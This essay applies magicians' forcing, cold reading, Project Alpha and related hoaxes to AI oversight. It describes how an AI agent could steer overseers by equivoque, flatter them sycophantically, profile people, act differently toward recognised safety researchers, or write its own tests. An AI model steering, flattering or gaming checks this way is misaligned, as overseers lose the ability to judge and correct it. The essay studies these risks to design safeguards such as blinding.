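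A third experiment replaced the cards with slips of paper naming Sydney, Bali, Paris and Mykonos. All 84 participants ended up with Paris. The experimenter used equivoque on 40 of them and told the other 44 at the start that they would get Paris, but still asked them to touch some slips. The equivoque group rated the impact of their choices at 62, compared with 44 for the group that had been told.

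The second figure is strangely high, given that these people's choices had no effect and the experimenter had practically told them so. Eleven of the 44 had forgotten the announcement and were astonished when the experimenter revealed a written prediction of Paris. Ratings like these are crude, and the difference between two groups is more informative than either group's score.

This time, inconsistency mattered. People in the equivoque group rated their agreement with "I was the one choosing the final destination" at 75 if the experimenter had treated their touches consistently, and at 45 if not. Part of this gap probably reflects real choice, since some people in the consistent group had touched Paris both times. But people may also be harder to fool when they can see the options and care about them. The researchers had picked destinations that people liked about equally, and nobody was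 going to Paris, so the experiment does not show that equivoque would work against a strong preference.

The force would no longer be certain to work if the magician had to announce beforehand that touching a card meant removing it. An agent could steer an overseer in the same way by asking which of two changes "stands out" and then treating the answer as approval or objection, whichever leads to the outcome it is steering toward. The overseer could prevent this by settling what each answer will trigger before giving one. No experiment here tested this defence, but it follows from how the trick works.

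### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Johansson and colleagues reported a related effect called choice blindness. In a typical experiment, as Pailhès and Kuhn describe it, a person picks one of two photographs of faces, and the experimenter secretly swaps it for the other. Most people do not notice. When asked to explain their choice, they give elaborate reasons for choosing the face they rejected, so these cannot be their real reasons. Other researchers secretly altered people's answers to a political survey and found that people could accept and endorse the altered views.

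The swap can have lasting effects. In a 2014 experiment, people who had been given the wrong face later rated it as more attractive and tended to pick it when they saw the pair again. Equivoque had no such effect in the holiday experiment, where the equivoque group rated Paris at 68, compared with 72 for the group that had been told. Pailhès and colleagues suggest that preferences may change because people justify their choice, which nobody in the holiday experiment was asked to do.

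If they are right, asking overseers to explain an approval afterward could make them more attached to it without testing whether it was sound. A fluent explanation would also be poor evidence that the overseer chose for those reasons. A saved copy of the original decision would at least reveal a swap.

### An AI that used forcing

In all of these experiments, a person did the deceiving or a computer only displayed cards. For *I made the choice, did I?* (2026), Wen and colleagues built magicians' forcing techniques into a conversational AI. Participants designed a virtual-reality environment while the AI steered the conversation towards a target set in advance. According to Toida, the AI narrowed the options with questions, reframed the decision, exploited ambiguity and had fallback strategies. Participants still reported relatively high levels of agency.

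To see how these techniques could fit together, suppose an AI is steering a participant toward choosing a beach. It asks whether they prefer the sea or the mountains. If they say the sea, it moves on to sand. If they say the mountains, it asks what they like about them, and when they mention the open view, it points out that a beach has one too. A magician with four cards has to plan every branch beforehand, but a language model can make up a new one in reply to whatever the person says.

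The experiment is the most direct evidence here that an AI can use forcing on people, but Toida's account gives no success rate or sample size. "Relatively high" agency also means little without ratings from people whom the AI did not steer. The researchers supplied the techniques, so the result does not show that an AI would discover them. Designing a virtual environment is also largely a matter of taste. Steering should be harder when an overseer can check the answer, such as whether code handles refunds correctly.

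The professional analysts who adopted a coding agent's preferences felt that these preferences were their own, but steering can also be measured without asking people how they felt. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) describes two experiments in which 2,012 people in total chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest, so any extra demand for them must have come from the promotion. Chatbot persuasion nearly tripled the rate at which people picked sponsored books.

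People do notice some kinds of steering. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults talk to a companion chatbot for a month without knowing its conversational goals. They sometimes felt pushed by its persistent questions, and they felt that it was taking over when it abruptly changed the subject. When the researchers revealed the goals, some participants felt empowered and others felt manipulated. However, this chatbot steered conversations rather than decisions, and it was not designed to be subtle.

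### How much the feeling of freedom is worth

Toida offers a theoretical explanation, not an experimental one, of why forced choices feel free. Toida distinguishes agency over a decision, an action and an outcome. In the criss-cross force, the spectator really does decide where to cut the deck and makes the cut, but the cut doesn't determine which card they get. Toida argues that because the decision and the action are the spectator's own, the outcome feels like their own doing too.

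On this view, the sense of agency should depend on how much of the process a force leaves intact, as well as on how strongly it influences the result. Ratings from different experiments loosely fit this prediction. Pailhès and colleagues cite an average control rating of 82 for the position force, in which the spectator does everything, and 45 for the criss-cross force, in which the magician handles the cards. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

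An overseer's feeling of having decided freely is no evidence that the decision was free of hidden influence. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent steered a decision. If steered and unsteered people feel equally free, remembering the decision as free should leave that estimate at 10%.

People do feel less free or less in control when they can see the influence on them. Those who saw through the criss-cross force felt less in control than those who did not, and people who had been told they would get Paris felt less free than the equivoque group. An overseer who feels pushed has a reason to re-examine the decision. Toida adds that a strong feeling of authorship may sometimes mean only that the source of the influence is hard to recognise.

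The researchers found the position force only by counting the choices of many people. Nobody in the cafeteria could have discovered it by examining their own thoughts. A company could similarly test whether an agent's presentation steers its overseers by randomly varying which option the agent lists first or recommends, then comparing what the overseers approve.

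## Cold reading: appearing to know a stranger

Cold reading misleads people about how much someone else knows. A cold reader, who may pose as a psychic or palmist, uses general statements, guesses and the client's reactions to appear to know a client they have never met. An overseer who overestimates what an AI system knows about a project might check its work less closely.

### A reading, line by line

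This reading is invented, but each line uses a standard technique. The client is visiting a medium, someone who claims to receive messages from the dead.

| Reader's line | Client's reply | What the reader is doing |
|---|---|---|
| "You're harder on yourself than people realise." | "That's true." | Opening with a statement that fits almost everyone |
| "I have an older man here. A J, or a G?" | "My grandad was called George." | Fishing with a question that covers several relatives and dozens of names |
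| "George, yes. There's a dog with him." | "He never had a dog." | Guessing something common, and missing |
| "It may make sense later. He's worried about some paperwork." | "We're still trying to sell his house!" | Dropping the miss and guessing again, since most deaths leave paperwork behind |
| "That's the house he keeps showing me." | "How did you know about the house?" | Taking credit for a fact the client has just supplied |

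The client supplied the name, the relationship and the house. The reader supplied two initials, some paperwork and a dog that never existed.

Clients can misremember who said what even when the reading is filmed. On the American television show *Hollywood Medium*, Tyler Henry asked his guest Ross Mathews why he was "connecting to Bambi". Mathews explained that his father, a hunter, would not shoot deer because of the film. In an interview afterwards, Mathews found it weird that Henry had known this. Mark Edward and Susan Gerbic, two sceptics who compared four such interviews with the broadcasts, concluded that all four guests credited Henry with statements he had not made.

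A crowd makes guessing easier. James Underdown of the Center for Inquiry, a sceptics' organisation, assumes that each of 200 people in a studio knows 150 others. On that assumption, a medium who asks the audience about a Margaret is asking about 30,000 people.

Hot reading uses facts gathered beforehand, such as from social media or from staff who chat with the audience before the show. Performers often combine it with cold reading. A client who stays silent and expressionless gives a cold reader very little information, but this doesn't stop a hot reader from using facts they already have.

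### One personality sketch for 39 students

The opening statement in a reading works because people accept general descriptions as descriptions of themselves in particular. Psychologists call this the Forer effect or the Barnum effect. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, describes how he gave a personality test to 39 students in his introductory psychology class. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and most of their 13 statements came from a news-stand astrology book. The students rated the sketch and the test from 0 to 5:

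| Rating | Students who gave it to the sketch | Students who gave it to the test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 13 |
| 4 | 18 | 25 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4.26 | 4.31 |

On average, students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. The student who liked the sketch least accepted five statements and rated it 2, yet rated the test 4. Students' ratings of the test were not significantly related to how many statements they accepted. Forer concluded that people who find a minimum of apt statements in a sketch accept the whole sketch, and then accept the test as well. An AI reviewer that opened with a few apt remarks about a project might earn trust for the rest of its review in the same way, though Forer's experiment cannot show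 how often this would happen.

Forer had no comparison group, and his students had heard from their teacher that the test was real. But the basic result has held up in much larger classes. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024) describes a fake test that 2,269 psychology students took online. Of these, 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work as psychologists.

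Several things make the effect stronger. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that people rate a description more favourably when they think it is about them personally, even if the wording is the same. In the 1970s, the psychologist C. R. Snyder found that people thought the same horoscope more accurate if the astrologer had asked for their exact date of birth. Flattery helps too. *The Power of Perception* reports that people found positive predictions about themselves, supposedly from an AI, more valid, personal, reliable and useful.

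Those predictions were fictitious. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) likewise found that people were generally convinced by invented predictions about their behaviour, whether the supposed source was AI, astrology or a personality test. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones. These experiments suggest that the label "AI" can lend authority to empty statements, as astrology can. They did not test whether an AI system could produce the effect through its own skill.

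### Why clients do most of the work

Ray Hyman, an American psychologist, read palms as a young man and came to believe in palmistry. Then a professional mentalist suggested that he tell clients the opposite of what their palms indicated, and when he did, the readings were as successful as before.

In a 1977 article on cold reading, Hyman attributed this to how people understand any conversation. Speakers leave much unsaid, and listeners fill the gaps from what they already know. A client who hears that "water was important" to a dead relative searches for a match and might find a fishing trip, a burst pipe or a career in the navy. The reader needs only a confident manner and a client who wants the reading to make sense. Hyman's palm readings are anecdotal evidence, not a controlled experiment, but they suggest that a reader can produce the effect without intending to deceive anyone. If so,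 a chatbot could produce it without having any intentions.

### Rating readings blind

A client's approval is weak evidence that a reading is accurate if the client knows who it was meant for. The remedy is blinding, which means withholding information that could bias the person judging. Suppose a medium gives readings for five people, whom researchers call sitters, without seeing or hearing them. Each sitter then gets all five transcripts without names and picks the one that fits best.

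By chance, a sitter picks the right transcript one time in five, so the expected number of hits among five sitters is 5 × 1/5 = 1. If the sitters choose independently, the probability of three or more hits is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

Three hits would therefore happen by luck about 6% of the time. General statements no longer help the medium, because if one transcript is so agreeable that all five sitters pick it, exactly one of them will be right, the number expected by chance.

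Without blinding, mediums' scores can look impressive. Gary Schwartz and colleagues at the University of Arizona claimed a positive result after a sitter rated 82% of the mediums' statements as "definitely correct". Wiseman and O'Keeffe (2001) objected that the sitter's judgement could have been biased and that the control group was inappropriate. As a rough comparison, Forer's students accepted on average 10.2 of 13 statements (78%), none of which had been written for them. The mediums' statements may have been more specific than Forer's. To find out, Schwartz would have needed other people to rate the same statements without knowing whom they were meant for.

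In *Testing alleged mediumship*, O'Keeffe and Wiseman (2005) tested several professional mediums with a method designed to prevent such problems and found no evidence of mediumistic ability. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, some statements scored highly no matter whom they were intended for. These tended to be general, such as a mention of a male relative.

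Some blind studies have had positive results. Julie Beischel, who advises blinding the medium, the rater and the experimenter (Psi Encyclopedia, *Mental Mediumship Research*), published one with Schwartz in 2007. Sitters compared two transcripts and picked their own in 13 of 16 cases, when chance predicts 8. Luck alone would produce at least 13 hits about 1% of the time if the choices were independent, but they were not fully independent because each sitter made two. The blinding also left the mediums with the dead person's first name, which can hint at age and background.

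O'Keeffe and Wiseman suggest using their method to test similar claims in clinical, occupational and forensic work. The method could also test whether an AI's comments on a project are specific to that project. Reviewers would read the AI's risk assessment of their project alongside four it had written for similar projects, all with identifying details removed, and try to pick out theirs. If they were right only one time in five, the assessment would probably be too general to be useful. This proposal still needs testing, and it would not catch a claim that was specific but false.

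### What AI systems can find out about people

A chatbot can fish for information as a cold reader does. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots that researchers had set up to draw out personal details. Users revealed up to 12.5 times more than they otherwise would have, according to a King's College London announcement reproduced in Price's *AI Chatbots Can Be Exploited to Extract More Personal Information* (2025). The typical increase was smaller, but the result is direct evidence that AI can exploit people's readiness to supply facts in conversation.

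The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had people and 35 AI models play a game in which they tried to infer a hidden personal fact about someone by talking to them, across 5,060 conversations. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists this kind of inference among the abilities its research has demonstrated in AI models.

As with a medium, a model's correct guesses mean little until someone compares its accuracy with chance. If 80% of the players had a brother or sister, a model that always guessed "you have a sibling" would be right 80% of the time without learning anything from the conversation. The game also covers only the first half of cold reading, gathering information. A psychic then uses the information to seem knowledgeable, which the game did not require.

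AI systems are also good at the research behind hot reading. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles a dossier on a person from sources anyone can search online. AI agents matched professional investigators on questions about volunteers' family, relationships and location, at one-eighteenth of the cost. The agent worked out one volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, which contained the house number and an abbreviation of the street name. It also found that another volunteer's relationships had overlapped, revealing an affair the volunteer had thought well hidden.

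爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds that 89 volunteers read their dossiers and rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average. On its own, this score would be open to Forer's objection, because the volunteers knew the descriptions were about them. The comparison with investigators is better evidence, and a correct street address is too specific to fit most people.

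An agent may not need to search for its overseer's identity. *User awareness in frontier models* points out that Claude Code gives the model the user's account email address, and models can also find names in settings and personal files. When Claude recognised certain people, it made different predictions about its own behaviour, with the largest differences for researchers in AI safety and alignment. Models rarely mentioned this in their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning could miss it. But a model's predictions about itself may be wrong, so the experiment does not establish that it would actually treat these overseers differently.

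Knowing about someone helps a persuader only if it changes what the persuader says. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants had given these details in a survey, so this was closer to hot reading than to cold reading.

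Compared with a human who lacked the data, GPT-4 with the data raised the odds of greater agreement after the debate by 81%. For example, odds of 1 to 1 would become 1.81 to 1, raising the probability from 50% to 64%. Without the data, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than a human, and having the data did not reliably help human opponents. The 81% estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 26% to 161%, and a much larger experiment by AISI found that personalisation adds little.

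### Sycophancy

A cold reader adjusts the reading to the client's reactions, and a chatbot can similarly adjust its answers to the opinions a user expresses. One form of this is sycophancy, which is agreement that pleases the user whether or not the user is right. VentureBeat's *The power of persuasion* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind include sycophancy, flattery and mirroring among the ways AI builds trust and rapport.

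*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, talking to a sycophantic model about a personal conflict left people more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the model's answers as better and trusted it more. This is close to Forer's result, except that an AI system wrote the flattering text and the text measurably changed what people intended to do. The conflicts were personal, so the effect on someone checking code could be smaller.

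If people prefer agreement, training a model on their ratings will tend to make it agree with them. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the update was too sycophantic, and said the company had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) also criticises training that optimises for short-term preferences. In the long-running studies it presents, people sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less, so what people choose is an unreliable guide to what benefits them.

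AISI found in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026) that the phrasing of a user's message also affects how sycophantic the reply is. As the title suggests, an overseer might do better to ask what the code does with a refund than to say the refunds look fine and ask the agent to confirm. Like a silent client, the overseer would then reveal less about the answer they hoped to hear. The agent could still mislead them, since it can be wrong without trying to please anyone.

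### Is a chatbot a mechanical psychic?

Bjarnason (2023), a web developer in Iceland, took the comparison much further in his essay *The LLMentalist Effect*, arguing that chatbots seem intelligent by the same means that psychics seem to know a stranger. In his account, enthusiasts are the most likely to use chatbots, and hype leads them to expect intelligence. A user asks a question and gets a reply that sounds specific but is a statistically likely continuation of the text. The user finds meaning in it, asks more and becomes steadily more convinced. Bjarnason thought developers had created this illusion by accident when they trained models on ratings from poorly paid workers, who had neither the time nor the expertise to check facts and so rewarded whatever sounded right.

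In *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called Bjarnason's essay fantastic. But *A psychic's con* (2025), a blog post, criticised the essay's title for making readers sceptical before they have seen any evidence, and Bjarnason for closing off a line of enquiry by remarking that real intelligence in these models would be completely unexplained. The second complaint is strong, because people can check that a system has solved a problem without knowing how it did so.

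Bjarnason was right that users' impressions are poor evidence of what a chatbot understands. The experiments with fictitious AI predictions and the research on sycophancy both support him. His worry about ratings was also reasonable. But he offered no experiment, and his claim that people who think themselves clever are especially easy to fool remains untested. Forer found no significant relationship between students' ratings and their grades, though 39 students are too few to rule one out.

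His stronger claim, that the intelligence is nothing but an illusion in the user's mind, has not held up. If chatbots' answers were as generic as a psychic's, they would fit other people's questions about as well. Forer could give every student the same sketch, but a fix for one company's billing code will not usually work for another's. Whether the fix works also does not depend on how the programmer feels about it.

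AI systems have since passed many tests of this kind. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the competition's graders marked its proofs. In 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a multi-step simulated cyberattack from start to finish. The agents that matched professional investigators had to find facts about particular people. A reply that only sounded plausible would have failed each of these tests.

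Bjarnason's account of training is also out of date. Developers now train models on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check, as well as on human ratings. Those checks reward correct answers, but much of what overseers judge, such as whether a plan is wise or a summary is fair, can't be checked automatically. On these tasks, a capable model can still learn to please its raters.

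## Project Alpha: two young magicians in a parapsychology laboratory

In 1979, two teenage magicians began posing as psychics at a university laboratory in St. Louis, and its director came to believe that their powers were probably real. The magician James Randi, known for exposing psychic fraud, directed the hoax and named it Project Alpha. Unlike a psychic's client, who wants a reading to make sense, these researchers were supposed to find out whether a claimed ability was genuine. People who test an AI system before anyone relies on it are in a similar position, because the system could mislead them during the test.

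### Loose conditions first

The laboratory studied parapsychology, which covers claimed abilities such as telepathy. James McDonnell, an aircraft manufacturer, gave Washington University $500,000 to run it for five years, and the physicist Peter Phillips directed it. Phillips hoped to find psychokinesis, the power to move or bend objects by thought. He was most interested in metal-bending, because the performer Uri Geller had made it famous in the 1970s.

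Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards applied separately and did not mention Randi. Press reports credited Randi with the idea, but Lance Storm writes that the two magicians suggested it to Randi. Storm's account is in his prologue to *The Project Alpha Papers* (Phillips, 2015), an archive of articles on the affair.

Phillips planned to start with loose conditions and tighten them if anything promising appeared. Strict tests might miss a real ability that needed a relaxed setting, but without them a fake one might look real. Randi himself recommended this order in a letter, according to a review of *The Project Alpha Papers* by Stanley Krippner (2016), who was president of the Parapsychological Association when the hoax came out. The plan is reasonable as long as nobody treats the early results as evidence.

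Randi also sent Phillips a list of precautions. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha*, he advised the laboratory never to let subjects change the procedure, and to watch for capricious demands that might make a trick possible. He wanted only one test object in front of a subject at a time and a conjuror in the room. He offered to be the conjuror at his own expense. Phillips replied that he could run proper experiments without Randi's help.

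### How the subjects ran the tests

Shaw and Edwards spent more than 120 hours in experiments. A Washington Post report attached to the CIA memo *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983) explains most of their methods. The explanation of the spoon trick comes from Randi.

| What seemed to happen | What the magicians did | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| A spoon bent after the lightest handling | Swapped the paper tags on two spoons after staff had measured them | Many spoons on the table, with tags on loops of string |
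| Edwards saw a picture inside a closed envelope | Pulled out the staples, looked, and put them back | Staff left him alone with the envelope |
| A key bent inside someone's closed fist | Picked up the key and bent it beforehand | Nobody was watching the keys |
| A metal rod slowly bent in a plastic mould | Bent the rod first, held it so that it looked straight, then gradually turned it | They could handle the rod before the test |
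| Streaks of light appeared on film | Took off the lens cap and snapped a picture | They could handle the camera |

The tag swap required no force. Suppose staff measured one spoon's bend at 20 degrees and another's at 25. Swapping the tags would make the first spoon seem to have bent by 5 degrees and the second seem to have straightened by 5, although neither had changed. Accurate measurement could not help, because the staff were mistaken about which spoon they were measuring. A permanent mark on each spoon would have prevented this mistake.

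The envelope test nearly exposed the hoax. Edwards dropped a staple in the dark room and could not find it. Just before the staff opened the envelope, he asked to feel it once more, announced what was inside and ripped it open himself, which destroyed the evidence of tampering. The staff counted the trial as a hit. Under a fixed procedure, the trial would have been void because the subject opened his own envelope.

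When an experiment looked too difficult, the magicians complained of "bad vibrations" and withdrew. They also reportedly studied the laboratory's videotapes to learn what the camera could see, and Edwards got rid of a watchful cameraman by choosing him as an assistant.

### Clues with innocent explanations

Randi warned the staff about possible trickery in 22 letters, and even sent Phillips a Christmas card telling him he'd better watch out. One night the magicians climbed in through a window and set up apparently psychic effects for the staff to find in the morning. Phillips told a colleague that a couple of young rascals had fooled him, but he did not tell his staff, because he could see no real motive for trickery. He had noticed that the two men could have cheated, but dismissed the possibility because of what he believed about their characters.

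In February 1982, Krippner and another visiting parapsychologist, William Braud, concluded that the two were part of a hoax. Braud had watched through a one-way window as one of them practised with what seemed to be invisible thread. A staff member called this habitual play-acting. Another said that some psychics in the past had cheated and still had real powers. An explanation like that makes a belief very hard to give up, because even catching the subject cheating no longer counts against it.

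Randi said he had told Shaw and Edwards to confess if anyone asked them directly whether they were faking, and that nobody ever did. A university spokesman disputed this. Krippner and Braud did raise the possibility that the two were working for Randi, and got jokes in reply. In Zetetic Scholar (1987), the sociologist Marcello Truzzi found Randi's complaint silly, because researchers had no reason to expect a fraud to confess. Good controls should work whatever the subject says. Similarly, an AI system's assurance that it has not cheated should be checked like the rest of its output.

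### What changed when the laboratory tightened the tests

In August 1981, Phillips showed a video of the two magicians at the Parapsychological Association's convention, along with a tape of faked metal-bending that he had requested from Randi. He introduced his own footage as suggestive and asked for advice. His colleagues wanted to know how the two tapes differed, and one said such work was setting the field back many years.

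Phillips then took Randi's advice and imposed strict controls, and the powers disappeared. The laboratory stopped working with the pair in 1982. Randi revealed the hoax at a press conference on 28 January 1983.

The change in results is striking, but the laboratory changed several things at once, so it is unclear which precaution mattered. The magicians say they used no trickery in these later experiments. The controls may have made cheating impossible, or they may only have made it too risky to try. Either would protect a laboratory from a false result. The difference matters more to someone testing an AI system, because a system that behaves well only under strict controls might misbehave once they are relaxed.

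### The laboratory's side

Phillips accepts that the magicians deceived his staff at first, but objects that most accounts leave out the later experiments, in which nobody cheated and nothing psychic happened. He argues that scientists in every field make mistakes and correct them, and that his laboratory did so before making any firm claim. In September 1981 the laboratory stated publicly that it did not claim conclusive evidence of psychic ability.

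The correction came late, though. The laboratory's 1981 report described "apparent psychokinetic metal-bending", and Phillips acknowledges that he added qualifiers such as "apparently" after talking to Randi and hearing a rumour that the subjects were tricksters. He told the Washington Post that he had once been 80 percent sure of their powers. The CIA memo goes too far in stating that the laboratory never published anything that even remotely suggested such powers. Its writer was also defending a secret government project on psychic "remote viewing", partly on the grounds that its viewers were known to have extremely high ethical standards, but Phillips had trusted his subjects too.

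Truzzi accepted that Randi had exposed credulity, but called the method sabotage, even if the cause was good. Some psychologists thought their professional association might have expelled a member for doing the same. The laboratory reportedly spent $10,000 on hosting and testing the pair. Berthold Schwarz, a psychiatrist who studied Shaw separately, wrote a monograph endorsing Shaw's powers but withdrew it before official publication. Schwarz said he had hoped Shaw could help his seriously ill daughter and that Shaw had encouraged this hope. Shaw denied encouraging it.

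Truzzi also objected to how Randi reported the results. Randi did not mention at his press conference that he had given Phillips an award less than a year earlier for reconsidering his loose controls. The hoax probably did not close the laboratory, although that is the popular story. Krippner points out that McDonnell had died in 1980, which left little prospect of money beyond the original five years. After the exposure, Phillips and Randi told the Washington Post that the hoax had been worthwhile.

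### Séances that witnesses misreported

Project Alpha had a precedent in the 1880s, when S. J. Davey found he could reproduce some of the effects of spirit mediums by trickery. Richard Hodgson, a leading psychical researcher, arranged séances at which Davey posed as a medium, and invited other researchers to write down what they saw. Their reports left out decisive events or put them in the wrong order. According to Truzzi, many witnesses described things Davey had not done, or described events in a way that ruled out the method he had used.

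Suppose a medium shows a blank slate, leaves the table with it for a moment, and returns with a message on the back. A witness who forgets the interruption will honestly report that the slate never left their sight. Even a careful reader of that report won't find the trick, because the report omits the moment when the medium took the slate away.

Some of the witnesses had earlier vouched for other mediums, so the experiment also weakened their earlier reports. It had no film as an independent record, so the comparison depends on Davey's and Hodgson's word about what happened. But the gap between what Davey did and what intelligent, attentive people wrote is too large to dismiss easily. Some witnesses insisted that the spirits had been real even after Davey confessed.

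### A laboratory that may have fooled itself

In 1988, *Nature* published a paper by the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste and colleagues, who reported that antibodies still affected blood cells after being diluted so far that probably no antibody molecules remained. *Nature* then sent investigators, including Randi, to his laboratory. They asked the researchers to repeat the experiment on samples labelled only with a secret code. WHYY's *What magicians can teach scientists about skepticism* reports that Benveniste could no longer tell the treated samples from the controls.

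A researcher who expects an effect may count doubtful cells generously in one sample and strictly in another without meaning to mislead anyone. Blinding prevents this bias whether or not it is deliberate, so the investigators did not need to find a cheat for it to work. Their single visit was a small test, and Benveniste rejected their verdict, but blinding also removes a common source of error when people rate readings by mediums.

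### What each safeguard blocked

Another case helps show what each safeguard does. A young man told researchers working with John Beloff, a parapsychologist in Edinburgh, that he could bend metal inside a sealed cube. He took the cube home to work on, and the researchers saw no tampering when they examined it afterwards. According to Beloff's associate Deborah Delanoy, quoted by Krippner, they sent it to Randi, who told them that someone had taken it apart and reassembled it. Once they knew this, they could see how it had been done. Randi then made two objects that were harder to open, and the young man never bent either of them.

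| Safeguard | What it blocks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tester sets the conditions | Swapped tags, a subject who opens his own envelope | Project Alpha and the sealed cube |
| The tester fixes the procedure beforehand | Abandoning a test that is going badly, deciding afterwards what counts as success | Project Alpha, where other things changed too |
| Observers make records at the time | Forgetting or reordering the decisive event | Davey's séances show the need for it, but did not test the remedy |
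| Judges work blind | Scores that follow the judge's expectations | Benveniste's laboratory and tests of mediums |
| Someone skilled in deception reviews the design | Methods that honest researchers do not think of | Project Alpha and the sealed cube |

Blinding has the best support, because it has worked in very different settings and its effect is easy to isolate. The evidence for expert review is weaker, because Randi was the reviewer in both cases.

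Randi's own record shows the value of fixing a procedure in advance. In his $10,000 challenge to psychics, described in Skeptical Inquirer (1982), both sides agreed beforehand on the conditions and any judges, and an impartial party held the cheque. But when he exposed Project Alpha, he announced that a Project Beta was already under way and did not say what it was. Months later he explained that Beta had tested whether parapsychologists would ask magicians for help, and declared it a success. Truzzi suspected that Randi had quietly redefined a failed plan, but admitted that he could not prove it. Someone who decides afterwards what a result means can almost always claim success, as a magician does with equivoque. Randi could have removed the doubt by leaving a sealed description of Beta with a neutral person at the start.

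Records can also help a subject deceive researchers. If Shaw and Edwards did learn from the laboratory's videotapes, the tapes helped them improve their tricks. Researchers should keep records where the subject can't study them.

Magicians can help without attending every experiment. The sociologist Harry Collins proposed, in an article that Phillips summarises, that researchers should challenge magicians to produce the same effects under the planned conditions. If a magician succeeds, the design doesn't rule out trickery. Truzzi compared this to companies hiring outsiders to try to breach their security. In 1983 the Parapsychological Association passed Krippner's resolution that researchers studying such feats should have a magician present or consult one.

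All these deceivers were human, so we can only infer that the same safeguards would restrain an AI system. Some safeguards carry over easily. A coding agent that writes the only tests for its own billing function is in much the same position as Edwards with his envelope, and the overseer can take that role away from it. Expert review is harder to transfer, because magicians have centuries of experience with sleight of hand and nobody has comparable experience with deceptive AI.

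### What a loophole proves

Finding a way to cheat does not prove that anyone cheated. The parapsychologist Charles Tart relied on this point when the science writer Martin Gardner criticised his experiments. Gardner reports in The New York Review of Books that Tart thought any result could be faked, so critics should not dismiss an experiment over a loophole unless they could show that the subject had used it. Gardner thought this standard was disastrous for research on psychic powers.

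Truzzi took a position between them. He argued that a loophole greatly weakens the evidence, but that a critic who asserts that the subject *did* cheat must support that claim. His distinction suits oversight well. An overseer who finds that an agent could have altered its own test results has good reason to withhold approval and rerun the tests, even without proof that it did so.

### Does scientific training protect people?

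Scientists have long fallen for such tricks. In the 1880s, the physicist William Barrett and his colleagues endorsed claims that a clergyman's four daughters and their servant were telepathic. The researchers had considered several ordinary explanations and looked for signs of trickery, and they were reassured when they found none. Performers can secretly pass messages with glances, coughs or the noise of a shoe. The Skeptic's Dictionary reports that the researchers took six years to discover that the girls were cheating.

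Scientists usually study things that cannot try to deceive them, such as metal, so a physicist can become an excellent experimenter without learning to look for a swapped label. This is a plausible explanation for why scientists were fooled, but these cases do not test it, because nobody compared scientists with people who lacked their training.

Defenders of the field reply that hoaxes are selected examples, because successful ones become famous and a hoaxer has no reason to publicise a failure. Randi also chose the laboratory deliberately. According to Truzzi, he apparently thought its large grant made it an important target. He had also hoped to win over a more prominent researcher but failed. Most of the parapsychologists at the 1981 convention were unimpressed by Phillips's video, and Randi told Truzzi that he was proud of their scepticism. They had an easier task than Phillips, since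 they had just seen Randi's tape of fakes and had not spent two years with the subjects. An outside reviewer of an AI system might have a similar advantage over the team that works with it every day.

The reply answers any claim about how *often* scientists can be fooled, but a few clear failures can still refute the claim that training is enough protection. Randi's own training did not protect him either. He was an expert on bent spoons, but in 1983 a fake newsletter fooled him. Dennis Stillings, who ran a small parapsychology group in Minneapolis, printed the newsletter, which announced a $217,000 fund for research and education on psychokinesis, and sent it to Shaw and Edwards. Randi responded with a mock award to a Minneapolis company for donating $250,000, although the newsletter had not named any donor.

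Project Alpha had only one main target, which is too few to estimate how often people miss a deception. Estimating that rate requires counting both the deceptions people catch and the ones they miss, as Anthropic did in its test with a dangerous command.

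## Who falls for scams, and why

In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), 6% of 5,173 US adults said they had personally lost money to a scam in 2025. The rate was similar across age groups, contrary to the popular picture of victims as confused pensioners. It was higher among people with lower incomes, people of colour and people without a bachelor's degree.

### Older people lose more, though not more often

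Official figures on age come mainly from complaints. The US Federal Trade Commission reports that people aged 60 and over who complained in 2024 were less likely than younger adults to have lost money, but their median loss was much higher. AARP, an American organisation for older people, puts the median loss at about $417 for people in their 20s and $1,000 for people in their 70s. It adds that older people tend to have more to lose.

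Shimpi's *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often* reports that 41.5% of complainants aged 19 or under in Illinois lost money in 2025, with a median loss of $129. Among those aged 80 and over, 16.0% lost money, but their median loss was $1,500.

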